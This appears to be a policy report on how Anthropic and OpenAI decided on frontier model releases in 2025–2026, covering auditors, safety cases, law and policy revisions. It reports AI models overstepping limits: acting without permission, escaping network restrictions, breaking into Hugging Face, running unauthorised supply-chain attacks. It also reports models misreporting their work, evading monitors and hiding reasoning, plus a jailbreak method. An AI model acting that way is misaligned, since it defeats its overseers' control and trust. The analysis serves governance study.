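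Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

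Before the 2024 American election, Brundage suggested in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that neutral auditors could attest that a company's claims were true without revealing all the evidence. Apollo's terms are a variation on this older idea, with the company under examination doing some of the attesting. Brundage also worried that a developer might deceive auditors by choosing which model to show them. Apollo will see selected models and training data, so readers of its reports will need to know who selected them.

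None of this gives the assessors a vote on a release. OpenAI also counts the programme towards its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An audit of controls is also a limited check, because a company could pass it by carefully following a bad procedure. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were sound.

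### Judging an argument instead of a score

Besides good access, a reviewer needs something to judge, such as a safety case. In a safety case, the developer makes a central claim, such as that releasing a model won't lead to a catastrophe, and breaks it down into smaller claims with evidence for each. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the smaller claims and whether those claims together establish the central one. In safety cases for AI, developers usually argue that a model is incapable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent it anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

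Apollo's assessment, which is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, has a similar structure. It will examine four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Laying the claims out like this helps show how they depend on one another. For example, the claim about past behaviour is weak unless the claim about detection holds, because a clean record in internal use is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt. If a case needs all four claims and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, the reviewer can be as little as 80 percent sure of the whole (1 − 4 × 0.05), which is far too low if the potential harm is a catastrophe.

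OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability, making such cases harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

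Safety cases suit the kind of evidence developers have, since a reviewer can weigh a benchmark score together with an expert attack and records of real use. But the reviewer still has to decide whether the case is "adequate", which remains undefined. A developer trying to meet a release date also has a strong incentive to write a persuasive case.

Independent review may not catch a danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record must be safe. For AI, paying a second team to argue that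 the model is dangerous, and letting the reviewers hear both sides, would probably help. Anthropic promises some of this in its own reports, saying it will put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk".

### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require developers to get a licence before they release a model. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and documents its reasons for the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI says its justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold, which would give the office something definite to check later. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or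 €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore interprets terms such as "systemic risk" when it enforces the law, subject to review by the EU's courts.

California's Senate Bill 53 mostly holds large developers to the frameworks they publish. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, but the law gives no official the power to approve or block a release. The state's attorney general can sue, and a court then has to interpret the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since it is much easier to prove in court that a developer exceeded a numerical limit than that it broke a promise to use holistic judgement.

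The California law puts numbers on the harm, and OpenAI's framework for complying with it covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. But the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Cases like this may eventually settle what some of these terms mean, but only after the models concerned have been in use.

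In June 2025, New York's legislature approved a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general and the courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor's amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, leaving duties to publish a framework and report incidents, with penalties for violations.

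### The Fable 5 directive

The most forceful government intervention so far relied on export control powers rather than a law about AI safety. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to that model and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

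The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

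Anthropic and the government seem to have applied different conditions. Anthropic aimed to limit the effect of narrow jailbreaks and to make universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, very hard to find. Its testers, including the US government and the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore considered its safeguards adequate, and argued that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. That may be true, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government never published a condition or evidence that would allow a comparison.

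Sexton writes that the officials who stopped the model had played no part in its earlier evaluations, and that they learned of the jailbreak from another company, which had discovered it. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the order to talks between those officials and Amazon's chief executive. Given Anthropic's earlier falling-out with the Department of War, he also asks whether the administration would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, the same way. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

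| Outside body | What it judges | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share | No |
| CAISI | Models that developers share | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreed questions on alignment and safeguards | No |
| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California courts, under SB 53 | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | No, but they can impose fines |
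| New York courts, under the amended RAISE Act | Compliance with the law's duties | No, but they can impose penalties |
| US Commerce Department | National security, under export controls | It can restrict access, as with Fable 5 |

In the United States, the bodies with the most relevant expertise can't block a release, and the department that blocked one had no published test for doing so. Anthropic complied with the order but said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

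### The case for an independent decider

Sexton proposes requiring every developer of frontier models to submit them for review before release. A model that failed could not go on the market. Reviewers would consult the intelligence agencies and publish as much of their reasoning as practicable. They could also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before others. He suggests that the decision could rest with either CAISI or a new kind of licensed private auditor called an independent verification organisation. These organisations also feature in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026.

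The main argument for an outside decider is that a developer judging its own model has a strong interest in the result. OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" may have been correct, but nobody without a stake in the release had the authority to confirm it. Developers have partly accepted this argument. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for stronger public institutions to run evaluations before deployment. But its later proposal for shared limits on capability leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

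An outside reviewer can decide whether a condition has been met even though it knows less than the developer. METR, for example, relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer doesn't have to repeat every test. It can run spot checks, require logs from the developer and refuse approval if the evidence is insufficient. This works only if the burden of proof is on the developer, as it is under a safety condition. If the reviewer had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would usually prevail because it knows more.

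Money is a more serious problem. Apollo's team of six will spend four months, or two person-years, on one set of questions at one company. Doing the same for two major releases a year at each of six companies would take 24 person-years. If each person-year cost $400,000, the total would be $9.6 million, almost two-thirds of CAISI's budget, and that would not cover bioweapons or cyberattacks. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, which seems a reasonable order of magnitude and small compared with what the developers spend.

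Private auditors would spare the public part of this cost because developers would pay them. As Sexton acknowledges, that could lead them to approve releases without proper scrutiny, since an auditor that blocks releases may lose clients. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to developers and setting the fees. Anthropic's rule that a reviewer's revenue shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies is also a useful safeguard, although few qualified organisations that work only on frontier AI could meet it.

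An independent body may also decide too slowly. Developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration, which Sexton cites as a warning, can take years to act. In June 2026 it approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had used for years. An independent body may well be too cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous model will face much more blame than one who holds back a safe one. Sexton proposes putting time limits on decisions and making them reversible where possible. But there must also be a rule for what happens when the time limit expires. If the model is then released, a developer can gain by submitting evidence slowly, and if it is withheld, an underfunded agency can block it by doing nothing. One solution would be to pause the time limit whenever the developer owes the reviewers information, and otherwise to give trusted users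 access when it expires.

Political control is the hardest objection to answer. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the Fable 5 letter, and Sexton warns that a future administration could use a power over releases for reasons other than safety. Private auditors wouldn't necessarily solve this. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" has 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce. The auditor interprets the threshold first, but the Secretary, a political appointee, decides whether to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill also doesn't require anyone to decide before each release whether the model should go out.

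Sexton replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, so the realistic choice is between a veto with rules and one without. The Fable 5 case supports him. A statute could require the government to name the condition a model had failed, disclose its evidence to the developer, and defend the decision before a judge within days. A determined administration could still punish a company it disliked, but doing so would be slower and more visible.

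Sexton doesn't say what would count as passing. The review would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?", and he accepts that the answer would be "an assessment, not a scientific fact". A government reviewer could therefore be as free to interpret "safe" as a developer is to interpret "significant". The advantage of an independent reviewer is that it can apply the same interpretation to every company and publish its reasons, as a court does. A regulator that kept its reasons secret would lose most of that advantage.

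## How developers decided on releases in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models without knowing whether the models had crossed a capability threshold. The companies treated each model as if it had, and added the safeguards for that threshold.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Under its policy at the time, it could keep its existing safeguards only if it was confident that the model was far enough below the threshold for significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one test, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could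 not rule this out as clearly as it had for every earlier model, so it released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which adds filters against weapons requests and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the same day with the old safeguards because it had ruled out that this model crossed the threshold.

OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and operates a virtual computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice "meaningful" help towards a biological or chemical weapon, but it treated the system as High capability and turned on the corresponding safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security in June 2025, as its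 models approached the biology threshold.

A precautionary classification avoids the need to define "meaningful" help. OpenAI had to decide only whether it could rule out that the agent's help was meaningful, and people who disagree about whether the help was meaningful may well agree about whether that can be ruled out. But "cannot rule out" is also a judgement, because it depends on how much doubt a company considers too much, and neither company published that threshold.

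The precaution was also fairly easy to take in both cases, because the safeguards were ready and the release could go ahead. The choice would have been much harder if the safeguards had been months away.

The third model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026. In OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence and classified the model as High as a precaution. But in the dispute over safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI argued that they weren't required because the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. It therefore treated doubt about the model's hacking ability as sufficient reason to require safeguards, but used doubt about its autonomy to excuse itself from the misalignment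 safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra

By August 2026 OpenAI was facing the next level up, Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets given only a broad goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, increased the protection of its weights, and began monitoring its reasoning during training and evaluation. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. This interrupted OpenAI's own research, whereas its earlier doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex had led it to add safeguards to a product.

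In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer version of ExploitBench, which contained 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

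This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, probably stronger than any benchmark score, but it doesn't establish the classification by itself. The first version of the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to attacks of all severity levels, and OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. It didn't say how many systems would count as "many", or which of the two versions Astra had met. It concluded "all together" that the model was Critical. That was a judgement, and it seems right to me, since wrongly omitting safeguards would have done much more harm than wrongly adding them.

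OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it announced that they did in the same post. It gave several figures in support:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI built traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.
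- In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

All of these are improvements on an earlier model, and OpenAI did not name a refusal rate or attempt rate that would have been too poor for release. Other evidence was less favourable. In its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, OpenAI said that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. The release depended on several safeguards, including monitoring of the model's reasoning, so OpenAI was relying on Astra's better behaviour to make up for weaker monitoring.

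In later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of the result from OpenAI's traps. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. Both results can be true, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. But if a safety condition had required a new model to respect its limits better than the last one, Astra would have met it on OpenAI's test and not on the institute's.

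OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most dangerous abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted these interruptions so that it could release Astra earlier.

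In November, OpenAI went further and offered selected customers a model made to find and exploit flaws, for use in authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The main safeguard for this model is the choice of customer. A Critical rating therefore doesn't prohibit a release, even of a model built for the dangerous task.

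### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

The system card for Mythos Preview said that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic thought that a public release would be dangerous, although the model had not failed any condition in the published policy. The company deserves credit for this, but an outsider who knew the policy and every test score could not have predicted the decision.

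KBC reports that Anthropic released a version of the model to the public several months later. The first public model in the same line appears to have been Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June together with Claude Mythos 5. By then, Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, after testers failed to find a universal jailbreak. The delay may also have reduced the danger slightly by giving defenders time to repair flaws the model had found.

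In April, Anthropic had said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely, but it had not said how well those safeguards would have to work. So in June, nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards had reached the required standard or whether Anthropic had become willing to accept more risk. A few days later, the US government suspended foreign access to both models.

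### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had decided not to. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it described its work to users.

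The reports that followed the Journal's give some idea of what this meant. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It also gave testers inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that it was more deceptive than its predecessors. (This was not the model that got around OpenAI's network restrictions during training on 20 September, as Mint points out.)

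Neither Jain's statement nor these reports give a number for the bar, the model's result or the distance between them. "Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but it's unclear on what scale. OpenAI's existing thresholds don't supply the number, because they cover abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, not a tendency to exceed authorisation. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI did call for a "very high standard" of alignment in models with Critical cyber capability, which might well include staying within scope. If that standard was the bar, OpenAI hadn't published a way of applying it.

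OpenAI may have required the new model to be no worse than the last one, rather than to meet a fixed standard. Digital Trends describes the problem as a regression, which would fit such a rule. So would the fact that OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier as its most aligned model so far, particularly on staying within its authorised scope. The rule would be easy to apply, because OpenAI could run the same tests on both models, but OpenAI has not said that it uses one.

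Jain said there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A strict rule against getting worse on any measure would block a model that had become slightly less careful and much more useful. A limit on unauthorised actions alone could easily be met by a useless model. For example, a model that stopped at the first obstacle would pass the clause drafted earlier, which allows 1 serious excess in 1,000 tasks. To prevent this, a developer would need a second figure, such as a minimum share of tasks completed without any excess.

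Most outside comment on the decision was favourable but wary. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute told reporters that it was a welcome sign, and that independent regulators approved by government should also monitor and verify safety. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence of what safety standard OpenAI applies, because a single refusal without a score is consistent with almost any standard the model could have failed.

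### What OpenAI's later releases say about the bar

Engadget reports that after September, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, find the cause of the problems, and train the model further with rewards for the right behaviour.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rating both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. The *Preparedness Framework* defines that level as helping OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. InfoCity says that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters because of these ratings, and made both models available to paying subscribers and through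 its API.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows only that OpenAI considered the model good enough. It presumably did better than GPT-6.1 Astra on scope and honesty, but OpenAI could instead have lowered the score it required. To tell which happened, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI required.

Critical ratings soon became routine at OpenAI. The company gave its first on 1 September, and by late November four of its models had one, including Sol, which OpenAI presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as an efficient model for everyday work. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so a future model that was far better at hacking would receive the same rating. Any further caution would depend on OpenAI's judgement of whether its safeguards were still sufficient.

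On 18 November OpenAI described its release requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, the requirements are a safety case process and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI expects them to slow its releases. OpenAI also says it can now stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Mint reports that in the September incident the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

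The 35-second limit is useful because an auditor could time it. OpenAI could make it a condition by promising not to train or release a model unless it had met the limit in a recent drill. But the most important requirement for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of alignment. Applying it requires knowing what the evidence must be stronger than, and OpenAI's September post on safety cases said the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Outsiders can't tell from this what OpenAI would have to find to hold a model back.

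### Staff doubts about unreleased models

The decisions so far concern models that a company has finished and wants to sell. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the next ones should go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed that this was possible.

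Some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products made with them. Some sources also said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

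OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the doubts exist.

The account should carry some weight, but Mills doesn't name the sources, so readers can't judge how much each of them knows. Two dozen people are also a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the report can't show how common these doubts are. A claim that a company's secret models are shockingly powerful is also flattering to the company, as well as alarming. OpenAI's own published finding that Astra was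 harder to monitor than its predecessor partly supports the account. However, that finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, while the sources seem to describe models that do so without being told.

If the sources are right, release conditions may matter less than they seem to. They don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. ITHome notes that OpenAI's staff can give internal models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure. A strict release condition could make this problem worse if a company responds by withholding a dangerous model but using it more widely internally. The remedy is to set conditions for training and internal use too, as OpenAI's framework does at the Critical level.

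### How often a published threshold settled the matter

For six of these decisions, the company gave enough of its reasoning to compare with what it had published beforehand.

| Model | Published condition | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | "Significant" help with weapons | Could not rule it out | Released with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | "Meaningful" help for novices | No definitive evidence | Released with stronger safeguards |
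| GPT-5.3-Codex | High cyber capability | Could not rule it out | Released with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None that required a restriction | Too good at finding software flaws | Limited to selected organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | Threshold met | Released with advanced cyber access restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No figure for scope or honesty | "Didn't quite meet the bar" | Withheld |

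No published score settled any of the six release decisions. In four of them, a threshold written in words determined which safeguards the company had to consider, but the company judged both whether the threshold applied and whether the safeguards were good enough. All four of those models were released. Companies kept the other two from the public, and no published threshold can be shown to have determined either decision. These cases suggest that thresholds have influenced how companies release models more than whether they release them.

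Six cases are too few to support a general rate, and they aren't typical. When a model is far below every threshold, as Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be, the threshold may settle the release decision so easily that nobody writes about it. Hard cases need judgement, but they are also where people want a release condition. The clearest numerical condition from this period, xAI's limit on dishonesty, did not stop the release of Grok Code Fast 1.

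The best evidence that a threshold changed a company's behaviour comes from August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of a level it had defined before the model existed. But the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's added urgency about safeguards: early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks before.

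## How release conditions are revised or dropped

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model usually does so before it has one, when the expected cost is lower. Suppose a developer sees a 20 percent chance that it will have to delay a model and lose $5 billion in sales. The expected cost of the promise is $1 billion, some years from now, while the promise earns goodwill from regulators, customers and job applicants straight away. If a model does reach the threshold, the developer faces the full $5 billion loss and has already had most of the benefit. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the time it is made can stop being the best when it has to be carried out.

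A voluntary release condition, unlike a loan contract, has no outside enforcer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Even under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer can change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification.

### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

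Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't provide them at once, the company would use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest steps.

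A footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

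In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and published Risk Reports. It doesn't include a general promise to stop if these measures prove inadequate. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

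Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

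Whether Anthropic must delay a highly capable model now depends on what its competitors are doing.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
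| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else | No promise to delay |

The last row covers the situation people worry about most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other cases, and in version 3.4 it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. That is a statement of intent, and an outsider couldn't show that Anthropic had failed to strongly consider a pause.

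### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives his reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that none of this relied on "commitments being ironclad", because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. He never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal, and METR's original 2023 post on such policies already suggested an escape clause.

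He thinks the pressure worked for ASL-3. Protecting models against jailbreaks needed help from many parts of the company, and he believes Anthropic would not have protected them as well without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The next level's goal, by contrast, was so far out of reach that it no longer made anyone hurry. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

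It also put pressure on the risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His testimony is valuable because companies rarely admit that their promises could bias their tests. But this bias arises only when the company that would be harmed by a result also judges it. Anthropic removed most of the potential harm to itself, but it could instead have let someone else judge the results. Karnofsky's evidence supports that remedy about as well as the one he chose.

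Karnofsky's other main argument concerns what he calls the grey zone, where a company can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it adopted ASL-3 as a precaution. Nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused alone in this zone to look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause could sometimes be right, but has little confidence that anyone can define when in advance.

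### The objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the sharpest critic in the discussion under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He had also predicted that Anthropic would change its security requirements before it had to meet them, and he says employees dismissed this. He thinks the damage went beyond Anthropic, because some people made plans assuming that AI companies would be able to stop China from stealing their models.

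Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that he had only been rebutting the claim that the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause. He said that it did, and that the later change to the text was a separate matter. Habryka wrote "That's not how commitments work" and compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then invokes a clause that lets it change its privacy policy and shares them.

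Karnofsky answers that "we can revise anytime" poorly describes a change that took him a year of effort. Such friction has some value, but it came from inside the company, and outsiders couldn't measure it. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Informed outsiders did read it that way, and GovAI's summary of the old policy describes a commitment to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready.

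Anthropic had warned readers in the old footnote that competitors' conduct could lead it to lower its safeguards, which weakens Habryka's case a little. But the footnote described a particular situation, and Anthropic didn't claim in version 3.0 that this situation had occurred. It wrote that the problem of one developer pausing while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen" but looked likely. Anthropic therefore used its general power to amend the policy rather than the footnote's exception. That power has no conditions attached, so the footnote didn't limit Anthropic's freedom to change the policy.

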